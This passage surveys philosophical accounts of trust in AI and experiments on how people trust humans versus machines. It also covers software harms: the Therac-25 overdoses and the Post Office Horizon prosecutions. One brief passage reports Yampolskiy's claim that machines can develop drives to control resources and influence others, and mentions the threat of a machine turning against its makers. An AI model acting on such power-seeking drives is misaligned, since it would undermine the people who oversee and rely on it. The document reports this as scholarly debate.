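The accounts so far describe what people do when they trust. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, ask instead what makes an AI system trustworthy. Companies and governments have published many lists of qualities such a system should have, such as safety, fairness and transparency. Simion and Kelp object that the lists do not explain why they include these qualities and not others. Goodwill theories cannot explain this either, because a self-driving car seems to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy even if it has no psychology.

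Their own proposal is that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its functions. A heart that beats too slowly to pump enough blood is not working as it should, and we can say so without supposing that hearts have motives. In the same sense, there are things a cancer model should do.

Simion and Kelp first consider whether a machine's obligations could come from its designers' intentions alone. Suppose the designers of a cancer model left out the ability to recognise the most ordinary kind of tumour. The model would work as designed, so it would count as no less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours. To avoid this result, they distinguish two kinds of function. A *design function* is what the designer intended the thing to do. An *etiological function* is something beneficial that things of that type have done in the past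 and that helps explain why they still exist. Knives, for example, still exist partly because cutting was useful to our ancestors. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Cancer models continue to exist partly because they find tumours, so one that cannot find ordinary tumours is failing in its obligations, whatever its designers intended.

On this account, the hospital's model is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to do what such models are for, and how strong is enough depends on the context. The account also explains why a quality such as explainability can matter for one system and not for another. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system has an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know how to improve their scores. They think a diagnostic system may have no such obligation to patients, because explaining its workings to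 a layperson would produce little understanding.

On this account, trustworthiness is more than reliability. The two differ in cases like Kant's daily walk, by which his neighbours are said to have set their clocks. Suppose a model that looks for tumours restarts every night at eleven, and a nurse uses the restart to time her break. The model is a reliable clock but not a trustworthy one, because it has no obligation to keep time. For finding tumours, however, a trustworthy model is one that reliably does what it is supposed to do, and the theory adds very little to what an engineer would say.

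The account also leaves some of the engineer's questions open. The function "find tumours" does not determine how many healthy patients the model may send for further tests to catch one more cancer, so someone has to settle that in a specification. The first system of a new type has no history, so its only functions are the ones its designers intended, which brings back the problem of bad design.

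### A function that works against the user

Simion and Kelp's paper drew four commentaries. Simion and Kelp replied in *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024), which appeared in the journal's 2025 volume.

The most serious objection, which J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup both raise, is that a system can perform its function perfectly and still be bad for the people who use it. Both use the example of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If it does this by promoting conspiracy theories, it still seems to fulfil its obligations, which would make it trustworthy. Carter considers limiting the account to systems whose function is to represent something accurately, as a cancer model does when it indicates a tumour. But then the account would not cover AlphaCode, which is built to write useful programs and which we might also want to call trustworthy or untrustworthy.

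Kelp and Simion reject that limit. They say that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be relied on to commit the murders he is ordered to. Moral norms govern whether we should use such a system or change it, but in their view those norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

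A variant of the hospital case shows a problem with this reply. Suppose a private clinic builds a model to send healthy people for expensive biopsies, and keeps it because it does this well. Kelp and Simion can still call it an untrustworthy *cancer detector*, since things of that type exist because they find cancer, but they would also have to call it trustworthy at selling biopsies. A patient who asks whether she can trust the model wants to know whether it is safe for her to act on its output. Only the first description helps her, and only because there happens to be a type with a better history to compare the model with. The recommender seems to have no such type.

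Nyrup would derive a system's obligations from the norms that *should* govern the social practice it takes part in. In medical diagnosis, those norms presumably protect patients, so he can condemn the clinic's model directly. Kelp and Simion reply that machines have also taken over human roles in factories, and that those machines are not plausibly subject to moral norms. This is a fair objection to the claim that machines have moral duties, but it does not affect the more modest claim that people should judge a diagnostic system's trustworthiness by what patients need from it.

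### Where the obligation comes from

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations at all. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a person whose mind is set on navigating vehicles and who survives because of her skill at it. Her design and her history both give her the function of navigating, but she has no obligation to navigate. He asks why a satellite navigation device should be different.

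Kelp and Simion answer that a thing is not obliged to fulfil its function in all circumstances. A navigation device is obliged to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a device that nobody ever installs in a car has not failed in any obligation. This makes the claim more precise, but it does not explain why the person in Choi's example has no obligation even in normal conditions.

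"Obligation" probably means less for the device than for the person. Saying that a heart should pump blood describes how a heart works properly, without implying that a failing heart is to blame. A person's obligations are requirements she can understand and answer for. If the theory needs only the weaker sense, Choi's example does not refute it. But then a machine that meets its "obligations" is one that works properly, and an agent-centred theorist who calls it reliable is not missing any fact about it.

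Choi's other objection is that an AI system might do more good than it has to, and that this should count towards its trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion reply that, on two of the three main views of actions that go beyond duty, there is some obligation to do them. They also compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. Parents might prefer that nursery, but it is not more trustworthy.

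Fei Song defends the goodwill theory. She argues that if trust can be betrayed and reliance cannot, then Simion and Kelp must accept that AI systems can betray us. She suggests that people should trust the whole network of people and machines, as long as the people in it are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. In the hospital, that would mean trusting a network that includes the radiologists, the managers and the company that supplies the model.

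Kelp and Simion accept that an AI system can betray someone, if betrayal means only failing to do what we have a right to expect of it. They also point out that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine is reliable. Suppose the hospital's model works well on everyone it examines, but the hospital invites patients by letters that people in temporary housing rarely receive. Song's conditions seem to be met, but those people still have good reason not to trust the arrangement.

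Kelp and Simion also argue on practical grounds that we need a theory on which AI can be trustworthy. They say that AI systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people who do not trust these systems may be unwilling to rely on them, which would harm their health. But a patient who distrusts such a system needs evidence that it finds cancers like hers. Without that evidence, her refusal may be sensible, and if she still refuses once she has it, it is hard to see how a theory of the word "trustworthy" would change her mind.

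| Account | What makes it more than reliance | The cancer model |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Not questioning whether the thing will perform | Trusted by a radiologist who accepts each result without a second thought |
| Ferrario, Loi and Viganò | Planning to rely without gathering more information | Trusted by a hospital that plans no further audits |
| Nickel | Giving discretion, and expecting the thing to serve its purpose as it ought to | Trusted when its clear result decides what happens; the designer takes the blame if it fails |
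| Simion and Kelp | Obligations that come from functions | Trustworthy if strongly enough disposed to do what cancer models are for |
| Song | Goodwill in the people who surround the machine | Reliable at most; the network around it can be trusted |

### Choosing a concept

Viehoff suggests that the dispute is partly about which concept of trust it would be best to have. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, on the grounds that the definition fitted the best theories of how planets form. Viehoff proposes four requirements for a concept of trust, and thinks that neither side's concept clearly does better on any of them.

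A concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance. Agent-centred accounts do this by identifying cases in which trusting someone can motivate them to do what they are trusted to do, while Nguyen's account identifies cases in which we have stopped checking. Both distinctions are useful. A concept of trust should also explain why trust can be rational and how it supports cooperation. Agent-centred accounts explain well how people respond to one another's expectations, and Nguyen's also explains how people get more done by handing tasks over to tools.

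An account of trust should explain how people feel when trust fails. Viehoff argues that they need not feel full-blown betrayal, even when the trust is between people. If a student he trusted to attend an online meeting does not turn up, he is slightly annoyed. He suggests that all failures of trust involve a sudden reversal of what someone reasonably expected, which a violinist also experiences when a bow breaks during a concert. This condition seems too weak to distinguish trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours would have been surprised if he had slept in, yet they are the standard example of people who rely on someone without trusting him.

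Finally, the concept of trust should distinguish distrust from an absence of trust. Hawley's account does this, and so do non-agential accounts. Non-agential accounts treat distrust as a readiness to keep questioning and checking, so someone can distrust a machine she has no choice but to use.

Viehoff concludes that either kind of concept would work, as long as everyone used the same one and knew what they meant by it. Critics of "trustworthy AI" worry that, without this shared understanding, people might apply the word "trust" to machines while keeping the assumptions about care and responsibility that belong to trust in people. Mark Coeckelbergh, who has written about trust in robots, calls people's attitude to machines "quasi-trust". Ryan replies that quasi-trust is misplaced trust.

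Viehoff answers that we could remove the confusion in two ways, either by stopping people from applying the word to machines or by changing what they understand by it. He uses an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Teachers asked what "parent" means may say a biological mother or father, but in practice they use the word for whoever looks after the child. The school could make the two match by changing its definition rather than its practice.

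He also objects that critics have overlooked what people lose if machines can be neither trusted nor distrusted, because people can then only decline to rely on them. When large companies deploy technology that is hard to understand and that people are more or less forced to use, he thinks being able to distrust it matters more than avoiding the misleading associations of trust. In his view, people who complain should not be told that distrusting a machine is a category mistake.

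The complaint is weaker than it looks, because an agent-centred theorist can still say that the cancer model is dangerous, that the hospital should check every result, and that the company which sold it is untrustworthy. But she cannot direct at the model the anger and resentment that go with distrust. Viehoff values that anger because he thinks it is useful, and he says it may be useful whether or not it is appropriate. But if a patient resents the model because she half-believes that it has let her down as a person might, she is making the mistake Ryan warned about, and the company may be glad that her anger is misdirected. How often people make this mistake is an empirical question, and Viehoff says we would need to know more about such effects to settle which concept to adopt. His own sympathies are with accounts like Nickel's, which extend trust to machines but keep the idea that the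 machines ought to perform.

### What the choice of word changes

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's protection, regardless of anyone's attitude toward it or whether it deserves trust. A hospital's login server is trusted in this sense even if it is full of faults, because anyone who takes it over may be able to open the patients' records. Engineers have reason to inspect trusted components, and they try to have as few of them as they can.

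If the hospital applied the same idea to patient safety, its cancer model would be a trusted component, because when the model misses a tumour, the patient can be sent a reassuring letter without any further check. This would be true whatever the radiologists felt about the model, and even if philosophers agreed never to use the word "trust" for machines. The choice of word also doesn't affect how many cancers the model misses or what tests it should pass before the hospital uses it.

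What follows from software having no will depends on the account of trust. On accounts that don't require agency, the lack of a will rules out neither trust nor distrust, so "this model cannot be trusted" can be an ordinary warning, which a bad record would support and a good one would weaken. A hospital that writes "trustworthy AI" in its letters to patients therefore needs to say whether it means that the model is accurate or that someone is looking after the patients.

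## Experiments on how people trust machines and persons

Holton's climber would feel betrayed by a companion who let her fall, but not by a rope. Agent-centred accounts rely heavily on such reactions, and experimenters can test whether people have them. Most pay people to play games in which a player can gain by trusting another player but loses if the other keeps the money. If people want to avoid betrayal as well as loss, and only persons can betray them, they should take a risk on a machine more readily than on a person when the odds are the same. This prediction conflicts with the common idea that people are wary of machines.

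### The price of being let down

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, devised a way to measure how much more reluctant people are to take a risk when another person, rather than chance, decides the outcome. They tested it on 145 students in the Boston area. A player could take a sure $10 or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In the trust game, an anonymous second player decided the outcome, and could either repay the first player's trust, which gave them $15 each, or betray it, which gave the second player $22 and the first $8. In two comparison games, a marble drawn from a bowl decided the outcome. One of these included a passive second person who received the same payments as in the trust game, and the other involved nobody else.

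The experimenters asked each first player for her *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would take the risk. They then compared it with the actual chance, which in the trust game was the share of second players who had chosen to repay. If the actual chance was at least as high as her minimum, she took the risk, and otherwise she got the $10. She had no reason to misstate her minimum, because her answer could not change the actual chance and a false one might make her miss a gamble she wanted or take one she didn't.

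The published payoffs give the break-even probability, p, at which the risk pays $10 on average:

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10, so 7p = 2, and p = 2/7, or about 0.29.

| What decided the outcome | First players | Mean minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, nobody else affected | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Marbles, another person affected | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Another person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

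People demanded much better odds when a person decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this *betrayal aversion*. To estimate its size roughly, suppose being let down by a person feels like losing another b dollars. The bad outcome is then worth 8 − b, and the break-even probability becomes (2 + b)/(7 + b). For this to equal 0.54, b must be nearly $4, about twice the $2 that the player loses by taking the risk instead of the sure payment.

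Players might instead dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or owing their winnings to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider these explanations and reply that employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who shirk, which none of these dislikes would explain. That shows people resent being let down, but it doesn't show that expecting to feel resentment raised the minimums in this game. The basic pattern does not seem to be peculiar to Boston, since *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found generally higher minimums for persons than for chance across Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

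A philosopher might object that this game doesn't involve trust. The second player has promised nothing, and the two never meet. On Hawley's account, trust requires a commitment, so the first player is only gambling on a stranger's decency. If so, the experiment measures how much people dislike being exploited by a person, and they might be much more averse to betrayal by someone who had given her word.

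### Replacing the person with a machine

A bowl of marbles is also a poor substitute for an AI system. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) used a closer one in their working paper *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, replacing the second player with a machine that made each choice as often as humans did. They checked that this change did not affect what participants expected others to do or how they felt about unknown odds. Participants still trusted humans less than the machine, as betrayal aversion predicts.

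Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger towards human partners. But it recorded participants while they were deciding, before anyone had let them down, so it may have picked up suspicion or memories of other people's behaviour. The result is therefore not direct evidence of how people react to betrayal.

In an earlier experiment, Wu et al. (2016) had people play a coin entrustment game, in which they chose how many coins to risk on the other player. They cooperated with supposed humans and robots at similar rates but came to trust the robots more completely. However, according to *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, the "human" was also a program, with some human-like quirks added. People may have trusted the robot more simply because it played more consistently, which would be a sensible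 reason to trust it.

In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) recruited 387 people, mostly undergraduates, for a game in which an investor received $10 and could send any whole number of dollars to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner could return some of it. Some investors had a human partner, while others had a "robot", a program that picked at random from the amounts people had returned after receiving the same sum. In a third version, the same program decided how much to return, but a person who made no decisions received the rest.

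Investors sent an average of $6.01 to humans, $6.11 to the robot and $6.18 to the robot with a human beneficiary. These differences could easily be due to chance. The third average suggests that the first two were not similar merely because investors' lower fear of betrayal by a robot was offset by lower generosity towards it, since it has no use for money. In the third version, a person could benefit but could not betray anyone, so investors with both motives would have sent more. But amounts varied so much within each group of 71 to 85 investors that the experiment could have missed a real difference of a dollar.

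The emotions differed more. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt various emotions on a five-point scale. The more money investors lost, the angrier they were, and this link was stronger with a human partner (0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) than with the robot alone (0.28) or the robot with a beneficiary (0.42). Gratitude for a good return followed a similar pattern, but frustration depended on investors' earnings in much the same way with every partner.

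Investors who sent little felt guiltier if a person stood to gain from the money, even when a robot made the decision, but not if the robot was alone. So guilt depended on whether the investor's choice affected a person, while anger and gratitude depended more on whether a person had chosen how to treat the investor. The pattern in anger is what one would expect from Holton's account. Still, investors who lost money to the robot reported some anger, so the difference between robots and humans was one of degree.

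### When the machine has taken the risk

In those games, the participant decides whether to trust. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) also studied how people act when they are the ones being trusted, in nine experiments with human or AI partners. In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could then give each of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. On average, the first player therefore does equally well either way if the chance of getting 70 is 30/70, or about 43%. Participants earned 50 cents for taking part and up to $2 more from the game.

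In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and a second game with 600 participants in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones. The table shows the results of the trust game, which 403 people played in the United States and 397 in Japan.

| Country | First players who trusted a human | First players who trusted an AI | Second players who repaid a human | Second players who repaid an AI |
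|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | 78% | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 68% | 79% | 66% | 56% |

American participants were about as willing to trust an AI as a human, but less than half as likely to repay an AI's trust as a human's. Distrust can't explain this difference, because participants deciding whether to repay already knew that their partner had taken the risk of trusting them. In Japan, the gap between repaying humans and repaying AI was small enough to be due to chance. People who had exploited an AI in either game reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

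According to Jones, trustworthy people treat someone's dependence on them as a reason to act. Many Americans in this experiment seem to have treated a person's dependence that way but not a machine's. They may have thought that nobody lost anything when they took the AI's points, which would fit Schniter and colleagues' results on guilt. But the Japanese results count against the view that such reactions follow directly from what a machine is, because the machine was the same in both countries.

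The machine was also hardly an AI, since it just cooperated with the same probability as the humans in the corresponding role. The experimenters told participants that it was "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" in much the way people are, so participants were reacting partly to this description.

Newer experiments use generative AI that produces text. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants knew in some rounds that an AI was deciding for the other player. They entrusted less to it than to a human, and the changes in behaviour reduced each side's payoff in the trust game by about 3.5%. Participants also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), which is the study's explanation for the lower trust. When participants did not know whether a person or an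 AI was deciding, expected payoffs did not differ from those in games between humans.

PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports similar results, possibly from the same project. People felt somewhat better represented when the AI playing for them was tailored to them, but the other players still reacted badly. People were especially willing to let the AI decide for them when the other player would not find out.

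These findings seem to contradict those of Delle Foglie and colleagues, whose participants trusted the machine more. The most likely explanation is that their participants knew the machine copied human choices and so expected the same odds from both partners. Participants dealing with generative AI had to guess how it would behave, and they expected it to behave a little worse than a person would. Someone who minds betrayal by a person more than failure by a machine can still prefer to deal with the person if she thinks the machine is more likely to fail.

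### When a machine seems to be an agent

Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam, who study organisations, have proposed a theory of how these effects combine. It centres on *perceived agency*, which is how far users believe a system can think, plan and act. As INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* explains, people who see little agency in a system judge it mainly by whether they trust its designer. As perceived agency rises, they give more weight to whether the system itself seems capable and benevolent, and to how betrayal by it would feel. A name, a voice and a friendly manner could therefore increase trust or reduce it.

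Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs can illustrate how both effects might work on one user. Suppose she thinks a plain program has a 40% chance of producing the good outcome (her estimates here are invented). She sees no possibility of betrayal, so she requires only a 29% chance and takes the risk. The program's maker then adds a warm voice. She now thinks the program means well and raises her estimate to 50%, but she also reacts to it as she would to a person and requires 54%. She stops using the program because her estimate, though higher than before, is now below the chance she requires.

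The theory has indirect support. Experiments on betrayal aversion show that people treat persons differently from chance, and Delle Foglie and colleagues found a difference in how people respond to persons and to a machine. But the theory is about what happens when the same machine seems more or less like an agent. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It found that human-like design made people see an AI as more human, while the effects on trust varied around the world.

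That result is compatible with Vanneste and Puranam's theory, but almost any result would be, because the theory allows trust to rise or fall. The measure of trust was also odd. Participants decided how many of 100 points to send to an AI after being told that it was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally should have sent nothing. A better test would ask people for their minimum acceptable probability with plain and human-like versions of the same program, keeping the odds the same. If the theory is right, people should demand a higher probability for the human-like version.

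A user's perception of agency in a machine is poor evidence that the machine has any. Some investors were angry with Schniter and colleagues' robot even though it drew a number from a list. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines AI as any automation to which the user attributes intent. By that definition, a chess program could be AI to a child but not to the engineer who wrote it. The definition is useful for studying users, but not for finding out whether the program has intentions.

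For the same reason, anger at machines doesn't refute agent-centred accounts, whose defenders can call that anger a mistake. The experiments do help show how often people make that mistake, which Ryan didn't measure. If Vanneste and Puranam are right that people who see more agency in a product pay less attention to its designer, a lifelike product may also draw blame away from the company that made it, as Ryan feared.

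### What people mean when they say they trust AI

People readily answer questions about trusting AI. Participants in the 2025 study of human-like design answered "How much do you trust the AI system?" on a scale from "Do not trust it at all" to "Trust it completely". They were also asked whether they would trust the system more than other humans. But a scale like this has no option for someone who thinks the question makes no sense. A low rating could express either reading of "cannot be trusted": that the system is unreliable, or that a program is not the kind of thing one trusts.

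In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,156 empirical articles. They included whatever the researchers called "trust", whether an attitude, a belief, an intention or a behaviour. They found that most of the work was exploratory and that Western countries dominated it. Combining these studies would not show whether ordinary speakers mean something more than reliance when they talk about "trust" in AI.

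There is even less evidence on "betrayal". Karpus and colleagues asked people about feelings such as anger, guilt and disappointment, but not about feeling betrayed, and betrayal was not among the six emotions that Schniter and colleagues analysed. Surveys that ask directly whether an AI system can betray someone are hard to find. A useful survey would describe a doctor, a dog, a rope and a chatbot each failing someone, and let people choose between "betrayed", "let down" and "stopped working". It should also ask those who choose "betrayed" whether they mean it literally, since people say that their own memory has betrayed them.

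Even a clear result would not settle the philosophical dispute. If nearly everyone said that a chatbot could betray them, Ryan could reply that this is the confusion he worries about. Viehoff could reply that people may have good reasons to keep or change the word "trust", whatever they now mean by it.

### From a few dollars to a hospital

The sums in these games range from about $2 to $30, and in most of the games strangers meet only once. A patient who relies on a cancer model could lose her life, and it is hard to say how that would change her reaction. She might be far angrier if the model was wrong than players are over a few dollars, or she might care so much about accuracy that it hardly mattered whether a person or a machine made the decision.

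One-shot games also cannot show what people do after a failure. Schniter and colleagues suggest that people may stay longer with an unreliable robot than with an unreliable person, because the robot makes them less angry. If that also happens in hospitals, a radiologist who would stop working with a careless colleague might keep using a model that misses just as many tumours.

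## Cases of harm by software, and who was held responsible

A careless radiologist and a model that misses just as many tumours do the same harm, although only the radiologist can be ashamed of it. This is awkward for people who think software is harmless because it has no will. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems are software, and software has no will.
2. Something without a will cannot intend to harm anyone.
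3. Only things that can intend harm are seriously dangerous.
4. So AI systems are not seriously dangerous.

The weak step is the claim that only things that can intend harm are dangerous. Asbestos and floods kill people without intending anything, and hardly anyone would defend the claim if it were stated outright. People assume it without noticing when they discuss AI because they often have one danger in mind, a machine that turns against its makers, and that danger does seem to require something like a will.

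The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), says that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that there is no reason to build such drives into machines. Yampolskiy, who regards much of this scepticism as denial, answers that research shows such drives can appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons without anyone building them in. Even if LeCun is right, a machine without these drives can still harm people, for example by giving a patient the wrong dose.

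A better version of the argument is that software can be harmful, but the danger comes from people. Samuel took a similar view when he replied to Wiener that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's. An objection on Yampolskiy's list is also similar, that malevolent use of AI is a human problem and not a computer problem. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives an example in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it 16 hours later, by which time it was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Floridi compares Tay to kitchen paper because it absorbed the nasty messages people sent it. He wants people to stop worrying about evil machines and pay attention to mistakes in how we design and use technology.

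If this is right, any serious harm from software should trace back to people who meant harm or were careless, and watching those people should be the way to prevent it. Two disasters involving conventional software test this claim.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the overdose or its complications. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

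The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays it needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable set for electrons, the filter would not be there to protect the patient.

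On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on the software for much of the checking. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by adapting routines from the older machines.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. The program then went wrong as follows:

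1. It had already looked up the beam settings for X-rays and begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. It was supposed to keep checking during those seconds whether the operator had changed anything. Because of a programming mistake, it stopped checking after the first part of the wait.
3. The operator made her correction after that and finished before the 8 seconds were up, so the beam kept its X-ray settings.
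4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The screen showed an electron treatment and the words "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose far below the one the operator had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when it paused. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died within a month.

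People had several reasons to believe the machine was safe. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, but put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. The machine also stopped so often for trivial reasons that operators got used to continuing treatment. When a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician in 1985 that he had burned her, he replied that this was impossible. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repairs had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as one reason its staff had not believed that the machine had overdosed one of their patients.

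The machine's record was misleading too. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with it over two years before the first accident there. A program that works nearly every time can still kill someone when it fails, and *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a page of course notes, lists confusing reliability with safety among the causes.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54 until Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, and the machine's operator worked out that it depended on the operator typing quickly. A physicist in Chicago then found the same bug in his Therac-20. His students, who made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, had been blowing the machine's fuses for years. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

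That comparison is strong evidence against the claim that harm requires intent. No one's intentions explain why the same mistake killed people on one machine and blew fuses on the other. The difference was that the second machine had something other than the program to protect patients from the mistake.

It also partly supports the harmlessness argument, because a programming mistake does not adapt to get around an interlock. A fixed barrier can therefore be enough to stop it, but the same barrier might fail against something that changed its behaviour until it got past. Software without a will lacks that danger, but its programming mistakes can still kill people, as they did in Tyler.

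The idea that the danger lies in people explains the Therac-25 accidents less well than it first seems to. Nobody involved wanted to hurt a patient, and the operator in Tyler was doing her job in the normal way. A defender of the idea can say that the danger lay in AECL's carelessness, and Leveson and Turner do blame its engineering practices more than the individual coding errors. But that is a claim about who should answer for the harm, and it gives a patient about to be treated no reason to think harm is less likely.

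The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986. It also made AECL rewrite its notice to hospitals, which had told them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape the switch open, but had not described the hazard. Another overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, involved a different software error, and AECL had to add hardware safeguards. Patients and families sued, but the suits that Leveson and Turner describe were settled, so no judge ruled on who was to blame. In one of those suits, the lawyers could not obtain information about the programmer's training or experience.

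### Horizon

Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, harmed people through the figures it displayed. The Post Office began installing it in branches across the United Kingdom in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. If they had less, the Post Office demanded that they make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

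Errors in Horizon caused some of the shortfalls. In a 2015 incident that the High Court later examined, a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, and it reported a shortfall of £24,000.

A subpostmaster could see the shortfall but not the program that had produced it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes how subpostmasters who blamed the computer could not prove a fault in any audit, investigation or trial, while the Post Office failed to disclose information that would have helped them. Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

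More than 700 people were convicted. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault.

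The view that the danger lies in people fits this case much better. Managers and lawyers, not Horizon, chose to prosecute, and they withheld evidence that would have helped the defence. But they could not have prosecuted in this way without Horizon's false figures, which were probably more convincing because they came from a machine. A jury can suspect a human bookkeeper of covering up his own theft, but nobody suspects an accounting program of that, so people may have found Horizon easier to believe because it had no will.

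The government has agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture, the floppy-disk software that Post Office branches used before Horizon. But in a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Metropolitan Police are still investigating the Horizon prosecutions, so criminal responsibility remains undecided more than 25 years after Horizon was introduced.

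### The presumption that computers work

English law made the subpostmasters' position worse, although people disagree about how much. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a statement from a computer in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was operating properly and that nobody had misused it. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that the section served no useful purpose. Without it, as Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* explains, courts would apply an older common-law rule and presume, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". The Commission took "mechanical instruments" to include computers. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000.

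A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But according to *The Data Bill*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, such evidence is rarely available to anyone without access to the system. A subpostmaster could show the jury a shortfall, but a theft would also have produced one.

Solicitors Journal treats the presumption as decisive, and reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal in its response to the Law Commission. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Both could be right, because a rule can shape a trial without anyone mentioning it if the prosecution knows it does not have to prove that the computer worked. Still, the old law might not have saved the defendants, because the Post Office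 could have called a witness to testify that Horizon was working properly.

The comparison with mechanical instruments resembles a mistake in AECL's safety analysis. AECL correctly assumed that software does not wear out, but then counted only hardware failures as ways the computer could go wrong. A court that asks whether a speedometer was in order on a certain day is asking whether it had broken since someone last checked it. A program's faults, however, are usually there from the day it is installed, and they stay hidden until, for example, someone types quickly or presses a key four times. Evidence that a program was working normally the day before is therefore weaker than the same evidence for a speedometer.

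The presumption was still law in March 2026. The Ministry of Justice had invited evidence on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and the UK government acknowledged in a press release that a change could help defendants to question computer evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords in February 2026 to bring back section 69, but withdrew her amendment after the minister suggested that there might be another solution. The law reform charity JUSTICE had supported the amendment in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because of what AI and deepfakes could do to evidence.

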